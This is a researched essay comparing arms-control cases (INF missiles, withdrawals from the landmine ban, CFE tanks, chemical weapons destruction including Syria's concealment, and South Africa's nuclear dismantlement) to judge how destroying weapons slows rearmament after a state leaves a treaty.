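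Russia denied this and said the missile's range was less than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to put the 9M729 on display. The Americans replied that they could not determine the missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy it. On 2 February the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, citing the 9M729, though President Trump had also complained that China was not bound by the treaty. According to the US Department of Defense, Russia suspended its own obligations on 4 March. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

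If the American account is right, Russia took about ten years to develop and deploy the missile, all while still a party to the treaty, so the notice period gave other countries no warning of it. Russia could probably have moved faster if it had not been hiding the work. The project seems to have begun within a few years of the inspectors' departure in 2001. This may be a coincidence, and inspectors who could visit only listed sites might have missed the project anyway.

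### What came back

The United States started preparing before it left the treaty. Congress authorised money for a new ground-launched missile in the 2018 defence budget, and for 2020 the Pentagon requested nearly $100 million for three systems that would exceed the treaty's limits. In August 2019, the month the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher. The US Army later acquired Typhon, a mobile launcher for the Tomahawk and another naval missile, the SM-6, and took one to the Philippines in 2024. Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile that the Army developed with the Navy, is a new design and has taken longer, and the Army missed its target of fielding it in 2023.

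After the treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of this range, and in 2025 it announced that it would no longer observe it. It had already fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, carrying 36 inert darts. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, describes the missile as probably the first two stages of a Yars-type intercontinental missile with a different payload. He estimates that it can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 kilometres. The US government traces it to the RS-26, which Russia first tested in 2011 and classed as intercontinental. On either account, Russia made a missile of the banned range mostly from one that the treaty had allowed.

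Around the end of 2025, the Russian defence ministry announced that an Oreshnik unit was on combat duty in Belarus, according to TRT World's *Russia deploys its newest Oreshnik missile system on combat duty in Belarus*. President Lukashenko said Belarus could receive at most ten systems, according to *Oreshnik has taken up combat duty in Belarus*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. The deployment seems to have continued. In *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, Murdoch (2026) reported in September that Ukraine's intelligence chief had said units of an Oreshnik-equipped brigade were there.

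These forces are small by the standards of 1987. Ten Oreshniks with six warheads each would carry 60 warheads, while the 654 SS-20s could carry nearly 2,000. The comparison is rough, because Lukashenko's figure covers only Belarus and President Putin said in 2024 that Russia had begun serial production. The US secretary of state spoke in December 2018 of several battalions of 9M729s.

The mix of weapons has also changed. Typhon and Dark Eagle carry conventional warheads, and nothing has replaced the nuclear-armed Pershing II. Shortly before the treaty ended, NATO said it did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Russia's new missiles are more like its old ones. The Oreshnik, like the SS-20, can threaten much of Europe with several warheads, although its estimated range is shorter. The 9M729 arguably gives Russia a capability it never had before, because the Soviet Union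 destroyed its only comparable missile, the SSC-X-4, without deploying it.

### How much the destruction achieved

The INF Treaty removed a class of weapon for nearly three decades. By the American dates, Russia went about 25 years without deploying a missile of this kind, and the United States went longer. Most of the credit for those years belongs to the continuing obligation. The United States fired a Tomahawk from land within weeks of leaving the treaty. It had Tomahawks all along, so it could presumably have done the same in 1999, but it was bound by its promise and had little interest in such weapons after the Cold War.

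Destroying the missiles probably did much more to delay a return to large numbers than to delay the first new missile. The record since 2019 supports the criticism that the treaty made a return easy by allowing so many similar systems, but only for the first few missiles. The Tomahawk and the SM-6 were Navy missiles, the Oreshnik was derived from an intercontinental missile, and Russia itself describes the 9M729 as an upgrade of a missile for its shorter-range Iskander system. Dark Eagle, the one new design, took longest. Seven years after the treaty ended, the known deployments are still a small fraction of what each side had in 1987. If the old missiles had gone into storage, a state that left in the 1990s could have put hundreds back in service quickly.

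Even that is uncertain, since the numbers may be small simply because neither government wants more. One case also cannot show what would have happened to the old missiles without a treaty. The SS-4 and SS-5 were already due for replacement. The Soviet Union broke up seven months after it destroyed the last SS-20, leaving INF sites in six of the new states. Some of those states might have scrapped the missiles anyway for lack of money or interest.

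Some evidence points the other way. Ivanov evidently still regretted the loss of the SS-20 in 2007. Soviet critics also resented giving up the SS-23, which they said had never flown 500 kilometres and was on the list only because the Americans insisted. China, which never joined the treaty, was building missiles of this range while Russia and the United States could not, so at least one major power wanted them.

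The missiles' age makes it even harder to judge how much destroying them mattered once the treaty ended. By 2019 even the newest would have been about 30 years old, and many would have needed replacing. A government that had kept them might have had to spend about as much on new ones. Early destruction protects the other parties most when a state leaves soon afterwards, and here no state left for 28 years.

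## States that destroyed landmines or tanks and then left the treaty

Finland finished destroying its anti-personnel mines in August 2015 and left the treaty that required this in January 2026, about ten years later. The INF Treaty lasted much longer, 28 years, after the last missile it banned was destroyed. Stored mines also probably age better than missiles, so Finland could likely still have used the ones it destroyed. It now wants to buy about as many as it gave up, and its plans give an unusually direct measure of the time and cost of replacing a destroyed stockpile.

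The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits its members from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy the ones they have. It covers mines that explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them. It permits mines meant for vehicles and charges that a soldier fires by remote control. Members have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the treaty's own figures.

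Five members, all neighbours of Russia, have left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), citing the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. The treaty still has 162 members. Article 20 requires six months' notice and keeps a state bound if it is at war when that period ends, so a government that fears a war has to leave well before one starts.

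### Finland's second million

Before it joined the treaty in 2012, Finland had about a million simple mines made by its own armed forces, according to Interfax's *Финляндия планирует вернуться к использованию противопехотных мин в январе 2026 года*. It finished destroying them in 2015, according to ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service. The army now intends to buy a million new ones for about €100 million. Some will have tripwires and others will respond to pressure, much like the old ones. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that about six Finnish companies could make them, and that the army wants contracts by the end of 2027 and production in Finland by 2028.

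The schedule has already slipped. In January 2026 the Finnish Defence Forces hoped to have the first new mines during 2027, according to a statement quoted in Gamereactor's *Finland anskaffer landminer og starter militær trening etter utmelding av traktaten*. By October they had signed no contracts. Deliveries will take several years, and the full order will not be complete until the 2030s, according to Європейська правда's *Фінляндія планує угоду щодо закупівлі мільйона протипіхотних мін* (2026). Finland expects to wait about two years after leaving for its first mines and at least four for the whole stock. Both waits are nine months longer if counted from April 2025, when the government announced that it would leave.

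These timelines are for peacetime purchases, and a country in a hurry could move faster. Ukraine, still a member of the treaty, is breaking it by making mines during its war with Russia, some of them on 3D printers. Finland, by contrast, is preparing an ordinary tender, and its armed forces have no plans to subsidise production lines.

Part of the delay comes from the treaty itself. Finland could buy mines abroad, but many of its usual weapons suppliers still belong to the treaty and are barred from selling them. A ban with many members can therefore slow down a state that has left it. The INF Treaty had no such effect, because the United States and Russia each made their own missiles.

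### Poland's much larger plans

Poland joined the treaty in 2013 and had destroyed more than a million mines by April 2016. According to The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat*, it told the United Nations in 1995 that it had stopped making them in the mid-1980s, so it has not produced any for about 40 years.

Almost as soon as Poland announced its withdrawal, two of its arms companies said they could make enough mines for the whole 800-kilometre eastern border, according to Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*. One was Belma, a state-owned company in Bydgoszcz that already supplied the army with other kinds of mine. Belma made about 100,000 mines a year and planned to make up to 1.2 million of all types in 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in Цензор.НЕТ's *Програма "Східний щит*.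 Like the two INF parties, Poland had kept factories that made something similar to what it had destroyed.

The Polish Armament Agency, which buys equipment for the army, has asked companies about supplying four types of mine between 2026 and 2028. Portal Obronny's *Wojsko Polskie pozyska nowe miny przeciwpiechotne. Agencja Uzbrojenia rozpoczyna kluczowe konsultacje* lists the quantities.

| Type | How it works | Number sought |
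|---|---|---|
| Directional | Throws fragments in one direction, usually when an operator fires it | 5.0 million |
| Bounding | Springs about a metre into the air and throws fragments all round | 4.5 million |
| Surface | Explodes on the ground and throws fragments all round | 3.0 million |
| Pressure | Explodes underfoot and kills mainly by blast | 2.2 million |

The total of 14.7 million is more than ten times the number most often given for the old stock, but nobody has ordered the mines yet. The agency is only holding preliminary consultations, and the defence ministry told parliament that its purchasing plans are classified. Belma's chief executive expected Polish demand to be far lower, at five to six million mines of all types, and a newspaper estimate reported by Polskie Radio put the need at 1.2 to 1.5 million. The treaty would have allowed many of the directional mines, provided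 that only an operator could set them off.

Poland could probably also have bought Jarzębina-S, the one system known to be in production, without leaving the treaty. Its cameras, radars and seismic sensors send data to an operator, who decides whether to fire. Spider's Web's *Mordercze miny weszły do produkcji. To polska inteligentna broń* (July 2026) reported that Belma and its partners had begun making the system under two contracts worth 700 million złoty.

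The other company, Niewiadów, is developing closer replacements for the destroyed mines. It is working on a tripwire mine and a pressure mine with a military engineering institute in Wrocław and preparing to resume production, according to Portal Obronny's *Fińskie miny kierunkowe w Polsce?*. It is also negotiating with the Finnish company Forcit on a joint venture to make directional mines in Poland. The *Landmine Monitor*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, says Polish production could begin as early as the end of 2026. That would be ten months after Poland left, and more than a year ahead of Finland if neither schedule slips again.

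Some of this speed came from starting early. The Wrocław institute began work on new types of anti-personnel mine before Poland had left the treaty, according to Spider's Web. The treaty bans development as well as production, so the work would have been a breach if it included mines that the victim sets off. Either way, counting from the date of exit understates how long Poland needs, as it did for Russia's 9M729 missile.

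Official statements can make the gap between leaving a treaty and rearming look shorter than it is. Just before Poland's withdrawal from the mine ban treaty took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said it would let the country mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged. The army had no anti-personnel mines at the time, so it would have had to rely on other kinds of mines for at least the first months.

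### Lithuania's missing supplier

The Baltic states had far fewer mines to destroy, and their plans are less advanced. Lithuania planned to start production with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025). In February 2026 its defence minister was still describing talks with Ukraine and Poland about jointly making anti-personnel mines. His budget for anti-tank mines and mine systems was €812 million up to 2035, as reported in Європейська правда's *Литва закупить протитанкових мін на понад 800 млн євро* (2026).

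Anti-tank mines, which the treaty never banned, were easier to get than anti-personnel mines. Lithuania received a shipment from Estonia worth more than €3 million in June, according to LRT's *Lithuanian military receives Estonian anti-tank mines worth over €3m* (2026). It had no such neighbour to buy anti-personnel mines from. Finland and Poland hope to sell them to the Baltic states, but the Finnish army had received no foreign requests by October.

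### Whether the governments regretted joining

Officials have mostly cited Russia as their reason for leaving, without calling the treaty a mistake. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, describes Russia as a long-term threat. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, came closer to expressing regret. She credited mines with slowing the Russian advance into Ukraine in 2022 and said, "It just turned out that these mines were needed," according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention to deploy its own production*. She added that in any war there would be mines on Polish soil, and the only question was whether some of them would be Polish.

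Her account fits the scrapping example, in which a crisis can make weapons worth rebuilding, although the mines were never very expensive, at about €100 each.

There is little sign that having no mines delayed these governments' withdrawal, though they knew that leaving would give them nothing usable at first. The lack of mines may even have made them leave sooner. A state with a large stockpile can wait until war looks likely and then give six months' notice, but a state without one must also allow years to rebuild it. This is conjecture, since the officials spoke about the threat and not about lead times, but the Polish deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, did say that Poland wanted "large quantities as soon as possible".

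The five states were arming against Russia, not other members, so destroying their mines early did nothing to protect the members that stayed. Russia never joined the treaty, destroyed nothing under it and has used mines in Ukraine. The delay in rearming protected civilians near the borders for a few more years, but militarily it mostly helped Russia. The mine withdrawals therefore show how long rebuilding takes in practice, but not how two rivals behave when both have destroyed their stocks.

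### Tanks, guns and aircraft

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals.

States had 40 months, until November 1995, to get rid of everything above their limits. They had to complete a quarter of the cuts in the first 16 months and 60 per cent within 28, so they could leave the largest share, 40 per cent, for the last 12 months. The United States also left the largest share of its INF missile cuts until last. States destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. Most conversions raised little military concern because the treaty let a state turn only a small share of its tanks into machines such as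 bulldozers and fire engines.

Before signing, the Soviet Union avoided some of the destruction by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It later promised to destroy some of these weapons too, but Russia kept large numbers of old tanks in storage there.

Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, in a dispute over an updated version of the treaty that NATO members would not ratify while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. It had fewer tanks in the treaty area than its limit allowed, and it objected less to that limit than to NATO's enlargement and the rules on where it could station forces inside its own territory. There is no sign that it left to replace the tanks it had destroyed. When it formally withdrew in November 2023, it was fighting a large war in Ukraine, and the NATO members suspended the treaty in response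 to the withdrawal.

That war gives the best indication of how useful the destroyed tanks would have been. Russia has lost several thousand tanks since 2022 and has replaced most of them by repairing Soviet ones from storage, because its factories build new ones far more slowly. Many of the tanks destroyed in the 1990s would have rusted by now, but some would presumably have gone to the front. Destroying an old tank can evidently still matter 30 years later if its owner would otherwise have kept it.

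Even without the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, NATO members often would not have kept the tanks they destroyed. The treaty allowed Germany more than 4,000 tanks, but Germany had only about 300 when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Budget cuts had removed far more tanks than the treaty required, and they are the main reason European armies were short of tanks. Rebuilding is slow. In 2023, Germany ordered 18 Leopard 2s to replace tanks it had given to Ukraine, and it planned to receive them in 2025 and 2026. Poland hopes to obtain millions of landmines in about the same length of time.

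Even here, it is hard to isolate how destroying weapons affects two rivals, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty entered into force and most of its non-Soviet members later joined NATO. Tanks that planners in 1990 had expected to fight against NATO in a European war ended up in NATO armies, and Poland and the Czech Republic sent some of theirs to Ukraine for use against Russia.

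## Chemical weapons: complete destruction of declared stocks, without an exit to test it

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans all chemical weapons and requires each member to destroy any it has. No state that declared a stockpile has withdrawn, so we have no evidence from the Convention of what a state rebuilds after leaving. It provides better evidence of how long it takes to destroy a large stockpile under inspection, and of whether inspectors can tell if a government has declared everything.

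Workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket containing the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents (OPCW, 2023). Russia and the United States had owned nearly all of it. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) puts Russia's declared stock at roughly 40,000 tonnes and the American stock at nearly 30,000. The other six possessors were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a state that the OPCW does not name, widely understood to be South Korea.

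### What counts as destroyed

The Convention defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and that makes munitions permanently unusable. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the text, which lets each state choose any method except dumping the chemicals in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. The INF Treaty, by contrast, had a separate procedure for each type of missile.

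The Convention does not define "essentially". Walker (2024), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office for 35 years, thinks any chemist would understand the intent, which is to break the chemical bonds that make the agent toxic (*Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*). A state could sometimes still recover an ingredient from the waste, such as the arsenic in the blister agent Lewisite, but starting afresh would be easier. Walker believes this is probably what the negotiators meant.

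Walker interprets irreversibility as a matter of time and cost, which is a modest standard. A state that has burned its nerve agent has to make any new agent from scratch, but it can do so as easily as a state that never had any, and more easily if its chemists are still working. Similarly, a state can crush a shell or cut a bomb in half and recycle the metal, but Walker notes that a factory could recast the metal as new munitions unless inspectors could visit at short notice.

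The United States burned most of its stock in purpose-built incinerators. People living near the last two sites, Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, opposed incineration, and Congress required the Pentagon to look for alternatives. Both sites used neutralisation, in which workers mix the agent with hot water or a caustic solution that breaks it down. Neutralising mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, produces mainly thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that a chemist can turn back into mustard agent. Pueblo therefore added a second stage, in which microbes digested the product.

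### Twenty-six years instead of ten

The Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, with one possible extension to April 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Rozei describes the American delay as two five-year extensions, but the Convention does not permit a second one. In 2011 the members instead told the states that would miss the deadline to finish as soon as they could and to report more often.

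The American programme was older than the treaty. Congress ordered the destruction in 1986, and it began in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*. By 2012 the Army had emptied seven of its nine sites. The last two, Pueblo and Blue Grass, held about a tenth of the original stock and took another 11 years. Pueblo did not start destroying weapons until 2015, and Blue Grass not until 2019. Blue Grass needed only four years once it was running, so most of the delay came from choosing a method and designing, building and testing the plants. Closing the plants will take another three or four years.

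Even if every state had kept to the timetable, most of the destruction would have come late. States had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. A state could have met every deadline up to the fifth year, then left with four fifths of those weapons.

The Convention required states to close their production plants within 90 days. They could not move weapons out of storage except to destroy them, and they could not replace ageing agent or casings. These rules stopped stockpiles from growing or being renewed before they were destroyed, but they were continuing obligations, so for most of the 26 years the other members depended on Russia and the United States keeping their promises.

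Syria shows that destruction can go much faster. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which were shipped out in 2014 for destruction abroad. Most were in bulk containers, whereas many of the American chemicals were inside rockets and shells with explosives attached. Other governments also supplied the ships and treatment plants. A similar effort for Russia's 40,000 tonnes is hard to imagine. Removal had most of the benefit of destruction, because Syria could not get the chemicals back once they had left, even before they were neutralised.

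### Destroying or converting the plants

The treaty also covers the facilities that produced the weapons. NACWC's *Destruction*, a summary by India's national authority for the Convention, reports 97 declared production facilities in 14 states. Several of those states had a facility but no weapons left. The states destroyed 74 of the facilities and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

Negotiators worried that a state could easily turn a converted plant back into a weapons plant. A state therefore needs approval from the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to convert a plant, and faces strict limits on what the converted plant may make. Inspectors keep extensive rights of entry for ten years after the conversion, and the Council then decides what happens next.

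According to Walker, as the ten years began to run out, Russia objected to any further checks, while other members wanted to keep some. In 2012 they agreed to at least one more inspection of each plant and five more years of monitoring. By 2024 seven of the 23 plants were still under monitoring.

Conversion thus made the other members dependent on inspections, which continue only while the owner stays in the treaty. A state that left could return a converted plant to weapons production without any inspector seeing it. If the plant had been demolished, the state would have to rebuild it, although it might adapt another civilian chemical plant instead.

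### What the inspectors could see

Inspectors first checked each declared store against the state's inventory. They chose which items to examine, sealed the stock and tagged munitions they wanted to sample. The state had to notify them at least four hours before each shipment left for a destruction plant. At the plant, inspectors watched the weapons arrive, monitored their destruction in person and with instruments, and checked the end product and the mutilated metal.

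Verifying the destruction took the OPCW 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction facilities and 236,150 inspector days, or about 115 per inspection. For a new plant, the OPCW also has to send the state a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction begins. For an agreement to produce quick results, such plans would have to be ready before it took effect.

As under the INF Treaty, these inspections were much better at showing that a declaration was correct than that it was complete. The main tool for checking completeness is the challenge inspection, which a member can demand at any site where it suspects a violation. No member had done so by the time the last declared weapon was destroyed.

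### Syria's second stockpile

Syria joined the Convention under foreign pressure after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people in August 2013. Inspectors verified the destruction of every chemical Syria had declared for removal and all 27 plants it had declared, so it had disarmed by the measure that works for other possessors.

OPCW staff doubted Syria's list almost from the start. From 2014 they identified 26 gaps and inconsistencies in it, and by 2026 they had resolved only seven. The OPCW (2024) was concerned about large quantities that Syria may never have declared, and about others that it had declared but whose fate nobody could verify. Meanwhile, Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

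Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened sites and archives. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared. Inspectors had visited just over 20 by May 2026, when they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Laboratories had already detected chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels.

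In June Syria amended its declaration to include a production plant, two stores, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the members restored Syria's voting rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to a briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

The finds so far are small compared with what Syria gave up in 2014, and the American delegate at the same meeting described the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction as empty. But they are good evidence of deception. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" his staff, as quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery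 of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia, Assad's former ally, rejects that conclusion. Its ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging the matter out for political reasons and said he had "reasonable doubts" about its findings, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

Arias was right that the deception had failed in one sense, since his inspectors never accepted the declaration. They could show that its figures were inconsistent by comparing records, samples and interviews. Finding the missing bombs was much harder, and they needed the help of a government that wanted them found.

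Even now, inspectors can't be sure of finding everything in Syria. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's foreign minister has cited landmines, damaged sites and records that the old government hid or destroyed as obstacles, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that another team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons in early November 2026. The OPCW may also have to cut back its work in Syria because of unpaid dues, especially from the United States, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

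Syria is the closest the Convention came to front-loading. Its government gave up a large declared stock within months but hid part of the programme. The speed did not cause the deception, but it meant that the visible success came long before anyone could judge whether the declaration was complete. A copied file of AI model weights would be harder to find than hidden bombs, which take up space in a building that someone may eventually search.

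### Nerve agents after Russia's stock was gone

The OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stock in 2017. The following March, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from exposure to it. The British government blames Russian operatives. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* also cites the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent of the same family. Britain considers it highly likely that another poison, epibatidine, killed him in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for these attacks.

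If Britain is right, Russia either left some agent off its declaration or made more later, and the attacks do not show which. An assassin needs very little nerve agent, and a small laboratory can produce it. The Convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of the chemicals it controls most tightly for purposes such as testing gas masks, so possessing a small quantity is not in itself a violation.

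These cases provide little evidence about the 40,000 tonnes that Russia destroyed, which were meant for battlefields. In the same statement, Britain accuses Russian forces in Ukraine of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, which the Convention allows for policing but not for war. It does not accuse them of using nerve agents. The lack of such an accusation would be consistent with Russia having no large stock left, but Russia might also have one and be unwilling to use it.

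### What negotiators could not settle in advance

Walker wrote his article for people who may one day negotiate irreversible nuclear disarmament. Much of his advice concerns questions that looked too simple to cause disputes. For example, the Convention has easier rules for old chemical weapons, such as shells left over from earlier wars, if they are no longer usable. An ammunition expert can often judge this by looking for rust or a deformed casing, but the commission that prepared for the treaty's entry into force never agreed on criteria. Inspectors instead used criteria from a few member states.

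He draws a different lesson from the dispute over converted plants. Negotiators cannot know which checks will make sense more than a decade later, and governments that once agreed on the danger may stop agreeing, so he recommends giving a permanent body the power to decide at the time. This worked tolerably for the converted plants, where members reached a compromise, but has worked less well at the conferences that review the whole Convention. The 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without an agreed declaration, largely because of Syria.

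Destroying the weapons also leaves the civilian chemical industry in place. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so inspections of chemical companies under the Convention have no end date. Walker says this second phase is meant to prevent "re-emergence" and has been much slower and more contentious than the negotiators expected. A nuclear treaty would face the same problem with reactors and enrichment plants.

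Walker expects states to negotiate such a treaty only if their relations are much better than they were during the Cold War or are now. He is probably right about relations at the time of signing, but they may have worsened again by the time a state wants to leave.

### What a possessor would have if it left

The Convention had 193 members in both July 2023 and November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Any member may withdraw on 90 days' notice. A former possessor that withdrew would not have its old weapons or, in most cases, its old plants, but it would still have its chemical industry, which inspectors would no longer visit.

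How long a state would take to rearm depends on how many chemical weapons it wants. Assad's forces used sarin three years after Syria's declared stock had left the country, while Syria was still in the treaty. They had either kept some back or made more. A stockpile of tens of thousands of tonnes would need large plants, filling lines and stores, which are harder to hide and slower to build than the facilities for a small supply. Verified destruction probably protects other states much better against an arsenal of that size than against a few bombs.

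It is also unclear how much of their stockpiles the two largest possessors wanted to keep. The Pentagon called its stockpile obsolete, and Congress had ordered its destruction seven years before the Convention opened for signature.

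## South Africa's nuclear dismantlement and its verification afterwards

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. The government that had built the weapons secretly dismantled them, then invited inspectors in. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors found hidden chemical weapons only after a new government opened the archives.

By 1989 South Africa had six nuclear devices and a partly built seventh. All used the gun-type design, the simplest kind, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who was one of the inspectors who came in 1993, counts only five of the six as usable weapons, because the other was suitable only for an underground test (*A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, 2020).

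### Dismantling first and joining afterwards

President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the weapons and join the NPT. Most of these dates come from Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee in charge of the work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 1990 | The plant that made the weapons uranium closes |
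| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk confirms the order to dismantle in writing |
| July 1990 | Technicians start on the first device |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa accepts inspection of all its nuclear material |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the weapons |
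| April–August 1993 | Inspectors make three main visits |

South Africa had nearly finished dismantling its nuclear weapons before any treaty bound it, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty before destroying their missiles. If South Africa had decided at the last minute not to join the NPT, that would not have brought the weapons back. Stumpf considers the dismantlement essentially complete by the end of June 1991, although the last uranium left the weapons programme eight weeks after South Africa joined the NPT.

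Kelley agrees that technicians had removed the uranium by 1991, but says that the rest of each weapon was still intact in 1992 and that they did not disable most of these parts until 1993. If he is right, South Africa belonged to the NPT for more than a year while it still had bombs that lacked only their uranium. To use them, it would have had to shape the uranium again and hide this from inspectors.

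The NPT applies only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to disclose a programme it had already ended. In October 1991 it declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium without explaining where they came from. According to South African History Online's *The Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the government had hoped never to admit to the weapons, but growing international scrutiny meant it could not stay silent.

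### Checking a programme that no longer existed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, started work well before de Klerk's announcement. In September 1991 its member states asked it to verify that South Africa had declared everything. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how inspectors examined operating and accounting records from the time and visited closed plants.

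Their main tool was a uranium balance. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. An enrichment plant does not create any more of it. The plant concentrates some of it in a small quantity of product and leaves the rest in a much larger quantity of waste, called tails. Therefore

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses.

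Inspectors who know the enrichment plant's uranium input, tails (the depleted uranium left over) and losses can calculate how much weapons-grade uranium it should have produced, and compare the result with South Africa's declaration.

The tails were the main difficulty in South Africa. According to Stumpf, more than 270 cylinders of tails contained far more uranium-235 than the weapons uranium did. Because tails have little value, the plant's operators had neither mixed the contents evenly nor measured them precisely. If the cylinders held three times as much uranium-235 as the weapons material, a 5 per cent error in measuring them would become a 15 per cent error in the estimate for the weapons. Each device contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), so a 15 per cent error across six devices would be about 50 kilograms, roughly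 enough for one more bomb.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium balance at both of South Africa's enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. A year later, once inspectors could include the uranium that had been in the weapons, they found the declared amount consistent with what the first plant could have made. They were still checking the low-enriched uranium, which is used in power stations. Their finding also did not rule out a small hidden quantity, which could fall within the measurement error.

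About a dozen inspectors took part in each of the 1993 visits, and most of them worked on the uranium accounts. Kelley was the only IAEA employee cleared to see weapon designs, so he conducted every interview that touched on them. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) puts the weapons investigation at about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium.

The weapons factory, called Circle, had kept a file on each device that recorded its manufacture, maintenance and destruction, so that outsiders could confirm the device had existed. An independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, had checked that all the uranium from the weapons had reached the Atomic Energy Corporation. Inspectors could compare these records with interviews, leftover parts and the uranium totals. When they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site, they traced it to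 contamination from a workshop that had handled both enriched and natural uranium.

South Africa also destroyed, under IAEA supervision, the two shafts it had dug in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. It had abandoned the site in 1977 after the Soviet Union and the United States detected the preparations, but inspected the shafts again in 1987 in case it wanted to demonstrate a weapon.

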